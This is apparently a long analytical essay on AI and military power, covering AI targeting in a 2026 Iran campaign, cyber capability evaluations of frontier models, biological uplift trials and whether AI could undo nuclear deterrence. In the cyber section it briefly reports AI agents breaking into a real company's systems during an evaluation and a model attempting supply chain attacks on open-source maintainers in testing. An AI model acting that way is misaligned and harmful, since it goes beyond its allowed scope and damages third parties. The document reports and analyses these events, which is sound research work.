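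American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS calls ten times what was possible before Maven. Cooper called the assault nearly "double the scale" of the opening attack on Iraq in 2003, according to Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). If both comparisons count targets struck, they conflict, because Cooper's implies that the military could hit more than 500 targets in a day without Maven, while CSIS's implies about 100. The tenfold figure may instead describe how many targets the staff could process. Cooper's comparison is the safer guide to how much harder the force could hit, though better aircraft and missiles may explain some of the increase.

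The running totals for the period afterwards come from CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet The First 13 Days* (2026) and its later sheets for 28 March and 6 April. The daily averages below are calculated from these totals and are approximate because the totals are round numbers.

| Period | Targets struck | Average per day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 28 February to 12 March | about 6,000 | about 460 |
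| 13 to 28 March | about 5,000 more | about 310 |
| 29 March to 6 April | about 2,000 more | about 220 |

The pace of strikes fell by more than half, though there is no sign that the software got slower. Good targets may have run short, or a limited supply of munitions and aircraft may have slowed the strikes. When American forces had struck about 5,500 targets, President Trump said on 11 March that there was "practically nothing left to target", but they later struck some 7,500 more.

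A faster pace of targeting leaves less time to check each target. Arquilla calculates that 500 targets a day allows just under three minutes for each. This assumes that staff handled one target at a time. Ten teams working in parallel would have had nearly half an hour per target. But the US Air Force aims for 1,000 targets an hour, which would give even ten teams only 36 seconds per target.

On the first day of the war, an American cruise missile hit a girls' elementary school in Minab. Klare reports more than 170 dead, most of them children, while Arquilla reports 150. Arquilla blames both the AI, which used data from before the school opened, and the people involved, none of whom checked recent satellite images. Officials told the New York Times that the cause was human error and was unlikely to be new technology. Klare considers AI's role unclear. He also cites a preliminary Central Command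 assessment that old maps did not show the school's conversion to civilian use, and that the site was added to an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision.

In each of these accounts, the record was out of date and a person could have caught the mistake. Analysts call the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it "automation bias," and shorter reviews probably make it worse.

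### Whether the campaign succeeded

American officials base their claim of success on three military objectives, which General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, listed as destroying Iran's missile and drone capabilities, its navy and its defence industry. He said that American forces had achieved all three in 38 days, according to Defence Industry Europe's *Operation Epic Fury*. By 10 March, Caine said, Iran's ballistic missile attacks had fallen by 90% and its drone attacks by 83%, though Iran may have been saving some of its weapons. By 6 April American forces had damaged or destroyed more than 155 Iranian vessels. The White House's *Peace Through Strength* (2026) added that Iran had agreed to a ceasefire and to reopening the Strait of Hormuz, the sea route for much of the world's oil.

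Caine's list left out several goals that the administration had announced during the war. Long War Journal's *How to assess America's 40 days of war against Iran* (2026) lists an end to Iran's support for allied militias, a guarantee that Iran would never have nuclear weapons, conditions for regime change, and "unconditional surrender". Ifri, a French research institute, found that one of five declared objectives, the destruction of Iran's navy, had been substantially achieved. It called the campaigns against the nuclear programme and the ballistic missiles partial successes, partly because 440 kg of highly enriched uranium was still hidden in several facilities. It judged that the efforts to change the regime and disrupt Iran's allied militias had failed.

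Arquilla argues more broadly that bombing an enemy's homeland has rarely won a war on its own, and that AI has not changed this. In Korea, American bombers flattened cities and the war ended in a draw. In Vietnam, they dropped more tonnage on the North than had fallen on Nazi Germany, and the United States lost. The 78 days of bombing in 1999 helped persuade Serbia to leave Kosovo but did negligible damage to its concealed ground forces. Arquilla thinks AI is far more useful close to the fighting, as in Ukraine, and cites a 2019 wargame at Fort Benning in which a small force with AI-run reconnaissance soundly beat a much larger one.

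Events since April have mostly supported him on Iran. The Times of Israel's *'Break the blockade'*, an AFP report published as the war entered its tenth month, says that Hormuz is effectively closed again, Iran refuses inspections of its damaged nuclear sites, and the talks are at an impasse. American forces had destroyed more than 700 mine systems, yet Iran was reporting ships hitting mines almost daily. According to The New Arab's *Is the Iran war really 'effectively over', as Trump says?*, Trump and senior officials have admitted that the war contributed to their party's defeat in the November midterm elections.

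Iran has not won either. *Outgunned, But Not Outplayed* (Shuker and Milburn, 2026) said in July that Iran was dictating the terms of the peace. By December, Iran was under an American naval blockade and its consumer prices had risen 85.8% in a year.

The United States won nearly all the engagements with Iran but still doesn't have the settlement it wants. In this campaign, AI capability produced destruction much more reliably than it produced power. Iran is a strong counterexample to the claim by Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, that a system that cuts the time from detection to strike from hours to seconds makes an adversary obsolete.

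The weak point was the assumption that enough destruction would make Iran submit, not the AI, and faster targeting could not correct that assumption. The Cipher Brief reports that American intelligence agencies had judged in February that even a long campaign was unlikely to bring a new government to power. The war also tested only the AI of early 2026, used mainly to speed up a familiar kind of bombing. A system that could have located all the hidden uranium, or kept the strait clear of mines, might have limited what Iran could refuse.

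### Who benefits from a military innovation

Michael Horowitz's *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) gives a fuller theory of Jim Mitre's point that adopting a technology has mattered more than being first to it. In his adoption-capacity theory, Horowitz, a political scientist, argued that the spread of an innovation, and who gains from it, depend on how much it costs and how much an armed force must reorganise to use it. High costs favour rich states. A need for deep reorganisation can hurt established powers, since they have more officers whose careers depend on the old way of fighting.

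Aircraft carriers required both money and reorganisation. Britain pioneered them, but the Royal Navy used them largely to support its battleships, while the United States and Japan later made them the core of their fleets. Nuclear weapons were expensive but required less reorganisation. Horowitz's example of the reverse is suicide bombing, which is cheap but requires a group to change how it recruits and operates. Older groups such as ETA in Spain did not adopt it.

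On this theory, AI drones should spread quickly, because their parts are cheap and commercial and an army fighting for survival has strong reasons to reorganise. Maven should spread more slowly. Few countries could match the $2.3 billion that the Pentagon has requested for Maven and a companion system in its 2027 budget, and the organisational demands may be harder to meet than the cost. A 2025 audit cited by CSIS found that the Pentagon still had no framework to guide the wider command network that Maven is meant to serve, and that parts of the military were duplicating each other's work.

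### Numbers against quality

Even an army that can absorb AI has to decide what to build with it. In a RAND report, *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues (2026) divide warfare into four contests and ask how AI could tip each one:

- **Quantity versus quality.** AI can fly a drone without a trained pilot, which makes large numbers easier to use.
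- **Hiding versus finding.** AI searches images faster, but an opponent can also use it to run decoys and false signals. Iran's hidden uranium suggests that finding is still hard even for a force with control of the air.
- **Centralised versus decentralised command.** Maven gives headquarters a better view. Local units that can act without headquarters are harder to paralyse.
- **Cyber offence versus cyber defence.** AI can find software flaws for an attacker to exploit or for a defender to repair.

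The report advises the American military to look for uses of AI that exploit mass, deception, mission command (telling subordinates what to achieve and letting them choose how) and cyber resilience. Much of this conflicts with the American habit of favouring small numbers of very expensive weapons.

The argument for mass has some mathematics behind it. ScienceBlog describes an example from the report in which 950 cheap drones beat a force of better ones, according to a model from the First World War. The classic model of that period is Frederick Lanchester's. Let A and B be the numbers on each side, and a and b the rates at which one unit of each destroys enemy units. Then:

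dA/dt = −bB and dB/dt = −aA

It follows that aA² − bB² stays constant during the battle, so side A wins if aA² is greater than bB². The numbers are squared because a larger force both deals more damage and spreads the enemy's fire. To beat 950 cheap drones, a force of 300 would need drones about ten times as effective, since (950/300)² ≈ 10. By the same rule, a drone that costs three times as much has to be nine times as effective to be worth buying.

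The square law holds only if every drone can attack any enemy drone. If drones fight one on one, numbers and quality count equally. Cheap drones that all run the same software may also share a weakness, so one new jamming method could stop most of the 950 at once.

In *The LLM Mirage*, Gupta and Reddie (2026) extend the case for cheap weapons, arguing that frontier models are the wrong thing to worry about. They report that Ukraine's military uses models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest large language models, on chips roughly 14 times less powerful than a leading data-centre chip. They also cite a dataset of Chinese origin for training a model to pick out radars and missile components on American and allied destroyers, a task that also doesn't need a frontier model.

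The main question for armies is whether AI lets one side destroy forces for much less than the other must spend to defend or replace them. Defence analysts measure this with the cost-exchange ratio, which is the amount one side must spend to counter each dollar the other spends on a weapon. If a defender fires a $1 million missile to stop a $20,000 drone, the ratio is 50. At that price, a defender can stop every drone and still run out of missiles. American forces reported intercepting more than 1,000 drones and 700 ballistic missiles in the first 38 days of the campaign against Iran. Ifri concluded from the campaign that production capacity and munitions stocks matter as much as weapon performance.

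If Gupta and Reddie are right, a few months' lead in frontier models matters little on this kind of battlefield, because small models are already good enough and the advantage goes to whoever can build the most drones and keep changing them as the enemy adapts. This seems right for guiding a drone onto a tank. It is less convincing for Maven, which uses a large language model, and Gupta and Reddie themselves include finding unknown software flaws among the dangerous uses of AI. Their best examples are also tasks that engineers already knew how to give to a small model, so they are weak evidence about what an army could gain if a frontier model invented a new weapon.

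## New weapons from faster research, and cyberattack as the first case

The case for cheap drones rests on the assumption that neither side has a weapon the other has never seen. A "wonder weapon", the first of RAND's five problems, would break that assumption by suddenly giving its first owner a decisive edge. Mitre calls the crippling cyberattack in his example a "splendid first cyber strike". The phrase adapts Cold War jargon, in which a "splendid" first strike would destroy all of the other side's nuclear forces. The suddenness matters as much as the strength, because rivals who can watch the owner build a weapon for ten years have that long to copy or counter it.

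### How faster research could produce a weapon

The first step towards a wonder weapon would probably be ordinary research done much faster, though nobody can say exactly what the weapon would be. In ChinaTalk's *AGI and the Future of Warfare*, Michael Horowitz imagines AGI as 10,000 Einsteins who never get tired. They might find materials that make aircraft harder to see on radar, or batteries good enough to make directed-energy weapons such as lasers practical.

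In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) explain why trying many ideas could matter more than genius. They imagine half a dozen mathematicians, each paid $20,000 a month, looking for a new way to break a code. A very efficient team might have one promising idea a year, at a cost of about $1 million. AI agents could generate and test a thousand candidate methods in a few minutes for a few hundred dollars.

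The AI's attempts cost $500 per thousand, or 50 cents each, which is one two-millionth of the price of the human idea. If each attempt were 100,000 times less likely to succeed, the AI would still produce twenty times as many successes per dollar. This advantage holds only where checking an answer costs almost nothing, as in codebreaking. A thousand attempts by the same model may also all make the same mistake.

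AI has already greatly sped up some research. Between 1994 and 2016, the accuracy of predicted structures for the most complex proteins rose from about 14% to 32%. Generous and colleagues calculate that at this pace, it would have taken until the 2070s to reach the accuracy that the AI system AlphaFold achieved within a few years. Another AI project identified nearly 400,000 new stable compounds, which would have taken about 160 years at the previous rate of about 2,500 a year.

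Both of these are large improvements in prediction, though. A predicted compound becomes a stealth coating only after somebody has made it, put it on an aircraft and flown it past a radar. In November 2025, Generous and colleagues knew of no AI breakthrough that could undermine American military superiority. They added that a country with one would try to keep it secret, so the lack of public examples is weak evidence that none exists.

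To show what faster research could mean for a navy, Pruet and colleagues suppose that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing technology advance ten times as fast as before. By 2040, the technology would be where the old pace would have put it in 2130, about fifty years after the US Navy plans to retire its Columbia-class submarines. In 2040, the last of those submarines would not yet have gone on its first deployment. The submarines are useful only while they stay hidden, so sensors that could find them would also threaten nuclear deterrence.

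The tenfold figure is an illustration, and nobody has measured anything like it. Engineers are, however, trying to use AI to pick out the faint magnetic trace of a submarine's hull from background noise. AI is also starting to help in the search for superconductors that work at higher temperatures, which would make very sensitive magnetic detectors easier to use at sea, but nobody has confirmed a breakthrough.

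Experts also disagree about whether AI speeds up science overall. Pruet and colleagues contrast the head of Microsoft, who wants to compress 250 years of progress in chemistry and materials into 25, with the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan. Kapoor and Narayanan warn that AI could slow science if it gets good predictions out of wrong theories, because researchers would then keep using those theories longer.

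### What stays slow

To get a century of progress in a decade, every part of the work has to go ten times faster. Most weapons programmes contain a lot of work that AI can't speed up that much. Take a ten-year programme in which research takes four years, and everything else (experiments, materials, testing, factories and training) takes six. If research becomes k times faster and nothing else changes, the programme takes

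T = 4/k + 6 years.

| Change | Research | Everything else | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 4 years | 6 years | 10 years |
| Research 10 times faster | 0.4 | 6 | 6.4 |
| Research takes no time at all | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Research 10 times faster, everything else twice as fast | 0.4 | 3 | 3.4 |

Making research ten times faster saves 3.6 years, and making it infinitely fast saves only another 0.4 years. Doubling the speed of the factories and tests saves far more than those 0.4 years.

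The same arithmetic reduces the speedup in the submarine example. If 40% of the work on undersea sensing went ten times faster and the rest stayed the same, overall progress would be about 1.6 times as fast (10/6.4). A decade would then bring about 16 years of progress instead of 100. That would still be a problem for a navy with submarines designed to last until late in the century, but the navy would have much more time to respond.

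Some weapons programmes involve a lot of slow work. Generous and colleagues note that construction of the first Columbia-class submarine formally began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and that even modest changes to nuclear warheads typically take a decade. An essay from West Point's Modern War Institute says that production would probably be held up even after an AI designed a brilliant aircraft or missile, because somebody would have to reconfigure assembly lines, find raw materials and hire skilled tradespeople, and general-purpose robots are still clumsy at much of this work.

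Some of these delays are avoidable. Simulation can replace some physical tests, and Generous and colleagues mention an AI weather model that runs 45,000 times faster than traditional ones. Peacetime budgets and procurement rules also cause some of the delay, and governments can drop them when they are frightened enough. The United States built an atomic bomb in about three years during the Second World War. A small drone with new software needs much less construction than a submarine, so the six years in the example could be six months for some weapons.

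The finished weapon still has to get past an enemy. *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, a sceptical essay from Perry World House at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that an AGI could in principle find the easiest route through prepared defences, but that even this route would be far from easy.

### Cyberattack, where the delays are shortest

Cyberattacks avoid most of these delays because the weapon is software. If AI is going to turn research into weapons quickly, it should do so first with cyberattacks. The public evidence from 2026 is also much better for cyberattacks than for any other new weapon.

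The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack on it takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the Anthropic model, announced in April, was the first to take over the whole network. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

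A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the same model succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. The model also completed a second simulated network, which no model had managed before, in 3 of 10 attempts. In February, AISI had estimated that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did much better than that trend predicted, though AISI could not tell whether they marked a new trend or a one-off jump.

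AISI's simulated networks were easy targets. AISI gave the model access at the start, nobody was defending the networks, and AISI did not penalize the model for actions that would have set off alarms in a real company. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended companies on its own, but could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

OpenAI made a stronger claim about its own model a few months later. On 7 August it announced in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability in the unreleased GPT-6 Astra. On 1 September it put the model in that category. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives two ways for a model to qualify, and either is enough:

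- It can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, and turn them into working attacks, without human help.
- It can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target from start to finish when someone gives it only a general goal.

OpenAI based the decision partly on tests in which experts had Astra work on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Astra found previously unknown flaws in both and used them to build working attacks.

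An outside firm found similar progress and also a limit. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, on tests that the security company ran with OpenAI, says that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real systems, while its predecessor solved 34. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. The two sets of results could both be right, since "hardened" covers a wide range and the tests used different targets. They do suggest that the word "Critical" shouldn't be read as "able to break into anything". (The danger isn't confined to tests, either. In July, OpenAI agents on a cyber evaluation broke into the systems of a real company, Hugging Face.)

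### Restricted release

Developers have responded by giving their strongest cyber models to chosen defenders first. Anthropic held Mythos Preview back from the public, and through Project Glasswing it let about 50 partners use the model to find and repair flaws in important software. It added about 150 organisations in June (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). OpenAI took a similar approach with Astra. Fortune (2026) reports that the small group with full access to the model's cyber abilities included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, most of which OpenAI declined to name.

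Finding flaws has proved easier than repairing them. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report from May, reports that Anthropic and its partners had found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities. Mozilla alone fixed 271 in one version of Firefox. Anthropic had also reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source software, who are often volunteers, but they had repaired only 75 of them (14%), and some asked Anthropic to slow down. That count came six weeks after the programme began, and the usual deadline for repairs is 90 days, so the share has probably risen since.

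The security expert Bruce Schneier doubted the whole account. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), he called it odd that almost none of the flaws had been patched, objected that Anthropic would not release the details, and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. A test by the security firm AISLE gives him some support. It found that openly available models could detect several of the flaws Anthropic had publicised, according to Fortune (2026). But AISLE gave the models an easier task, because it did not have the models search an entire codebase, as Anthropic seems to have done.

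In one respect, Anthropic's data are better than Schneier allows. Independent firms did most of the checking on 1,752 of the flaws in open-source software that Mythos Preview had rated as serious. About 91% were real, though only 62% were as serious as rated. AISI's tests are also independent evidence that in April Mythos Preview was ahead at carrying out attacks, which is a different skill from finding flaws.

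It was not ahead for long. GPT-5.5, which came out the same month, also completed AISI's 32-step attack, in 3 of 10 attempts, although the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, passed on a report that OpenAI was about six months behind. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports AISI's view that such skills increasingly emerge from general improvements in programming and autonomy. If that is right, any company that builds a good enough general model will also get the cyber skills. Open-weight models were four to seven months behind by July.

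The defenders chosen for a restricted release can include agencies that also carry out cyberattacks. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in April that the National Security Agency (NSA), the American agency for electronic spying, was using Mythos. The Financial Times, citing unnamed sources, later reported on the model's offensive role. TechRepublic's *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning* says the agency had begun exploring offensive uses, while Tom's Hardware's *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims* says it was already using the model for them, with about six Anthropic engineers inside the agency. Both articles rely on the Financial Times story, so they count as one piece of evidence. But if even the weaker version is true, a restricted release can give one government's hackers a better model than its rivals' defenders have.

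### Whether cyber capability is strategic power

Access to a rival's networks is a weapon that an attacker can lose suddenly. A missile still works after the enemy learns about it, but a software flaw can't be exploited on any machine that has installed the fix, and the attacker can't control when that happens.

Restricted release speeds this up, including for countries outside the programme. If Mozilla repairs Firefox with an American company's model, the repair also protects a Chinese ministry that installs the update. Defenders can use the same models on their own networks. AISI spent two weeks using various frontier models to search a test version of its own cloud platform, and found and fixed several real problems.

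Even a successful attack may not get the attacker anything. In December 2015 hackers cut off electricity to more than 200,000 customers in Ukraine for several hours, but Ukraine's government did not change course. The bombing of Iran did far more physical damage than any known cyberattack, and it has not produced the settlement Washington wants. A government that can withstand such bombing seems unlikely to give in to a cyberattack unless the damage lasted for months and the attacker could credibly promise to stop.

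Cyberattacks are also hard to use as threats. To make a threat believable, the attacker may have to show which systems it can reach, and the victim can then disconnect or repair them. Spies don't have to reveal what they can reach, so cyber access is more useful for learning a rival's plans than for forcing the rival to change them.

Mitre's "splendid" strike would be a partial exception, because it rules out only a retaliatory cyberattack. The victim may still have missiles, and a nuclear power that suddenly lost its networks might conclude that something worse was coming.

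The opposing case is that an attacker who acts quickly could benefit from the flaws before they are repaired. Richard Danzig argues in ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber* that the first mover has a "significant but perishable" advantage, regardless of whether attack or defence wins in the long run.

AISI's numbers give a rough idea of how much an attacker might do. If a model has a 30% chance of taking over a given network on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.7^10, or about 97%. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of one attempt with the older Claude Opus 4.6 at roughly $85. If a stronger model costs ten times as much, ten attempts on each of 1,000 networks would cost $8.5 million, about the price of eight or nine interceptor missiles at $1 million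 each.

This greatly overstates the attacker's chances if the networks are well defended, because the first failed attempt might alert the staff and make the other nine much harder. It overstates them less for hospitals, small suppliers and local governments, many of which have nobody watching at night. AI has already reduced the work needed to run real campaigns. China used Anthropic's models to automate a spying campaign against 30 organisations, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026).

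An intruder who gets in before a flaw is repaired can stay after the repair, until somebody notices and removes them. So four months of exclusive access might have results that last for years. This is probably the best reason to take a short cyber lead seriously, and a count of patched flaws doesn't measure it.

Such access would be most useful alongside ordinary force. If an attacker could disable a country's air defences for one night, its aircraft could strike before engineers restored them. The cyberattack would need to work only once, and bombs or troops would supply the pressure. But the attacker would have to be confident that it would work on the right night, against systems the defender may have isolated or updated since the last test.

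A few months of exclusive access to a much better cyber model would therefore be a strategic advantage. Some rivals' networks would be compromised, and all rivals would have to assume that theirs might be. The public evidence does not show anything close to a decisive advantage. Mythos Preview's visible lead lasted weeks, the models have beaten undefended networks more convincingly than defended ones, and nobody has yet used one to force a government to make a concession. A secret model could have a longer lead and do better against defended networks.

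### Biological weapons

Many people also fear that AI could quickly make biological weapons available. Unlike software, a pathogen requires laboratory work, and a person can read correct instructions and still fail to carry them out.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested this directly in a randomised trial. In it, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks resembling parts of the work needed to produce a virus. One group could use AI models and the internet, and the other could use only the internet. About 5% of the AI group and 7% of the internet-only group completed the core sequence of tasks, a difference that chance can easily explain. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, so a modest benefit remains possible. The trial used models from mid-2025, which are well behind current ones, and it did not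 test how much AI could help trained biologists.

Developers have been more cautious about their own models than that result might suggest. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make such weapons. OpenAI said in June 2025 that its models were approaching its "High" threshold for biology, and in July it began treating one of them, ChatGPT agent, as High. Both companies acted as a precaution, and neither had shown that a novice could use its model to make a working weapon.

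A contagious weapon would be a poor instrument of dominance even if AI made it easy to produce. Its owner couldn't confine it to an enemy's territory, so it could spread back and kill the owner's own people. Nor could the owner stop it after the enemy surrendered or use a small amount as a warning. A state might try to vaccinate its population first, but it would be hard to vaccinate millions of people without raising suspicion, and the pathogen could evolve until the vaccine no longer worked. These drawbacks wouldn't deter a group that wanted mass death for its own sake and would need only one successful attack to cause it.

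## Whether AI could undo nuclear deterrence

A country that would lose every conventional battle can still refuse to surrender if it has nuclear weapons that its enemy cannot destroy first. This limits how much power a country can gain from any new weapon. The American economy is almost 15 times the size of Russia's and almost 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet Washington struggles to get either government to do what it wants, largely because both have nuclear arsenals. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani make this comparison in a Foreign Affairs article that the Bulgarian site Fakti republished as *Could AI Change Nuclear Deterrence* (2025). An AI lead that gave the United States more wealth and better drones but left the Russian and North Korean arsenals intact would add to advantages that have so far not been enough to make either government comply.

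A second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after suffering a nuclear attack. A counterforce strike aims to destroy an opponent's nuclear forces before they can be used. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue that whether AI could make a counterforce strike succeed matters more than who builds AGI first. In their view, the winner of the AGI race will not rule the world unless AGI can disarm nuclear powers, in which case the winner could soon be the only nuclear power and dictate terms to everyone else.

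A country can gain many lesser advantages despite nuclear deterrence. American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because a threat to start a nuclear war over the invasion would not have been credible. Goldstein and Salib expect that a country with AGI could likewise win one proxy war after another without being deterred. If the United States lost the race to AGI, it might have to accept Chinese expansion in the South China Sea, but it could still protect its own territory.

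### The case that AI could disarm a nuclear power

Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, thinks AI could make a disarming strike practical. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, lists six things that an attacker must manage at the same time:

| Requirement | Why it is hard | What AI-assisted research might offer |
| --- | --- | --- |
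| Prevent launch on warning | The victim can fire its missiles before the attacker's warheads land. | Missiles that arrive within ten minutes, and cyberattacks that confuse the warning systems |
| Destroy submarines | They are very hard to find. | Satellites that detect them and underwater drones that follow them |
| Destroy mobile launchers | They disperse in a crisis. | Constant radar coverage from space |
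| Destroy silos | Each needs almost a direct hit. | More precise missiles |
| Stop surviving missiles | Interceptors cost more than missiles. | Tens of thousands of cheap interceptors in orbit |
| Overcome the nuclear taboo | Fallout could kill tens of millions of people. | Small, precise warheads that might kill tens of thousands |

Pimpale mainly argues that physics allows all of these, but that each has cost too much at the necessary scale. He expects that AI-assisted research and development could make military hardware about ten times cheaper by the mid-2030s, which would let an attacker afford to work on several of the requirements at once. His argument is more convincing for satellites than for the taboo, since a leader may refuse to kill tens of thousands of people however cheap the weapons are.

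*Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, a longer essay by Pimpale, argues that a strike on a rival's nuclear forces would be easiest as a surprise attack in peacetime. Russia and China then keep their mobile launchers in garrisons and have only a handful of submarines at sea. The attacker would have to find those submarines and hit everything else before the rival could respond. Pimpale estimates that the rival's leaders would need at least 15 minutes to assess the attack and order a response. If the attacker built its forces openly and the rival concluded that it had no chance, the rival might give in without a strike.

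Pimpale estimates that an attacker would need two to five years to build all this after gaining a sufficient lead in AI. He puts the current American lead over China at about seven months. A follower that close could start its own cheap construction long before the attacker was ready, so his argument requires a much larger lead than anyone seems to have now. He expects secrecy and AI-driven AI research to widen the gap.

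### Missile defence and the cost-exchange ratio

Cost matters most directly in missile defence, where stopping a missile has long cost more than building one. In Pimpale's example, a country can build another nuclear missile for $1 million, but its enemy needs a $10 million interceptor to stop it. The cost-exchange ratio is 10, so the enemy can't afford to keep up. If the interceptor cost only $100,000, the ratio would be 0.1, and the country building missiles couldn't afford to keep up.

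But a fall from $10 million to $100,000 is a hundredfold cut. The tenfold cut in Pimpale's forecast would bring the interceptor to $1 million and the ratio to 1, which favours neither side. (His longer essay does mention reductions by "orders of magnitude".)

The example also assumes that one interceptor stops one missile. Pimpale says that the United States has 44 interceptors against long-range missiles, each with a 55% chance of a hit. If misses are independent, it takes six interceptors to stop one warhead with more than 99% probability (1 − 0.45^6 ≈ 0.992), so the 44 interceptors would be enough for seven warheads. Decoys put the defence at a further disadvantage because they are much cheaper than interceptors. The last row of this table assumes that each missile releases nine decoys that the defence cannot tell from the warhead, and leaves out the decoys' small cost.

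| Price of an interceptor | Interceptors per missile | Defence spending per $1 of missiles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $10 million | 1 | $10 |
| $1 million | 1 | $1 |
| $100,000 | 1 | $0.10 |
| $100,000 | 6 | $0.60 |
| $100,000, against nine decoys | 60 | $6 |

AI might learn to recognise the decoys, which would bring the ratio back down to 0.6. Winter-Levy and Lalwani point out that the AI would need reliable data on the decoys, and that a rival has a strong incentive to hide them or to stage misleading missile tests. A rival could also avoid the interceptors, for instance by smuggling a small nuclear device into the country.

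Pimpale uses the accounts of two American launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, to show that large savings are possible. Research and development makes up 28–48% of their spending, and sales and administration another 21–22%. Most of this spending is on office work that AI might do. The remaining 31–51% is the "cost of revenues", which covers materials, components, assembly, launch operations and some engineering.

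If AI did all the research, sales and administration for nothing, the companies would still have to pay the cost of revenues, which is the other 31–51% of their costs. Their total costs would therefore fall by a factor of about two or three. To cut total costs by a factor of ten, they would also have to cut the cost of revenues by a factor of three to five. Pimpale answers that the prices of the components they buy include other companies' research costs. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is pointing, can cost more than $100,000, although its physical parts may cost only a few thousand. Defence products also carry extra costs for paperwork and security clearances.

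This answer is reasonable for specialised parts made in small numbers, but weaker for a weapon made by the thousands. A $1 billion development programme adds $10 million to the price of each rocket if 100 are made, but only $10,000 to the price of each interceptor if 100,000 are made. Most of the remaining cost is materials and factory work, and Pimpale's forecast doesn't assume better robots will do that work. The accounts also leave out the cost of keeping interceptors in orbit and replacing them as they wear out.

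Even so, a rich enough superpower might not need a favourable ratio. Pimpale envisages about 100,000 interceptors in space. At $1 million each, they would cost $100 billion excluding launch, which the United States could afford over several years. But a rival could respond with more missiles and decoys.

### Finding every submarine

Submarines are the hardest targets. Pimpale would look for them with two kinds of satellite. Radar satellites can sometimes detect a moving submarine's wake on the surface. Laser satellites might find even a stationary submarine down to about 200 metres, but only in clear weather. Neither could track a submarine continuously, so underwater drones would have to follow it.

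In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence* (2026), Winter-Levy gives several reasons to doubt that AI could make submarines easy to detect. Seawater blocks almost all electromagnetic radiation, so navies mostly have to listen for submarines, and only low-frequency sound travels far. Shipping is making the oceans noisier while submarines are getting quieter, and submarines are already so hard to detect that they sometimes collide with each other. AI can combine faint signals from many sensors and filter out more of the noise, but only if the sensors pick up a signal.

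Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, notes that the drones have little room for batteries and that communication under water is difficult. Covering enough ocean would take better batteries and smaller electronics as well as better AI. A threatened navy could also jam the sensors, play recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers, or keep its real submarines in defended waters near home. Winter-Levy cites a study by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to stay reliable for at least another 20 years. That forecast would be less trustworthy if AI greatly sped up research on undersea sensors.

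Even very good detection may not be enough, because the attacker has to find every submarine, and a single one can carry as many as 200 warheads, according to Winter-Levy. If the attacker has an independent 95% chance of finding each submarine, its chance of finding all six in a small fleet is 0.95^6, or about 74%. For a fleet of twelve, the chance is 0.95^12, or about 54%. To have a 99% chance of finding all twelve, it would need about a 99.92% chance of finding each one. It would then have to destroy them before they fire.

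The chances probably aren't independent, though. Submarines of the same class have similar hulls and make similar noises, so a method that finds one is likely to find the others. A storm might hide all of them. In the extreme case, the method has a 95% chance of finding all twelve and a 5% chance of finding none. This raises the chance of finding the whole fleet from 54% to 95%. But if the method fails, all twelve submarines survive, with as many as 2,400 warheads. An attacker would have to accept a 5% chance of full retaliation, and could not rehearse the whole attack to check that estimate.

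Navies have come fairly close before without modern AI. During parts of the Cold War, the United States trailed every Soviet missile submarine on patrol, according to the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, a summary of research by the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press. Winter-Levy attributes this partly to the noise of Soviet submarines and partly to the narrow straits they had to pass through to reach the open ocean. He doesn't think the Americans were ever good enough to disarm the Soviet Union.

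### Mobile launchers and silos

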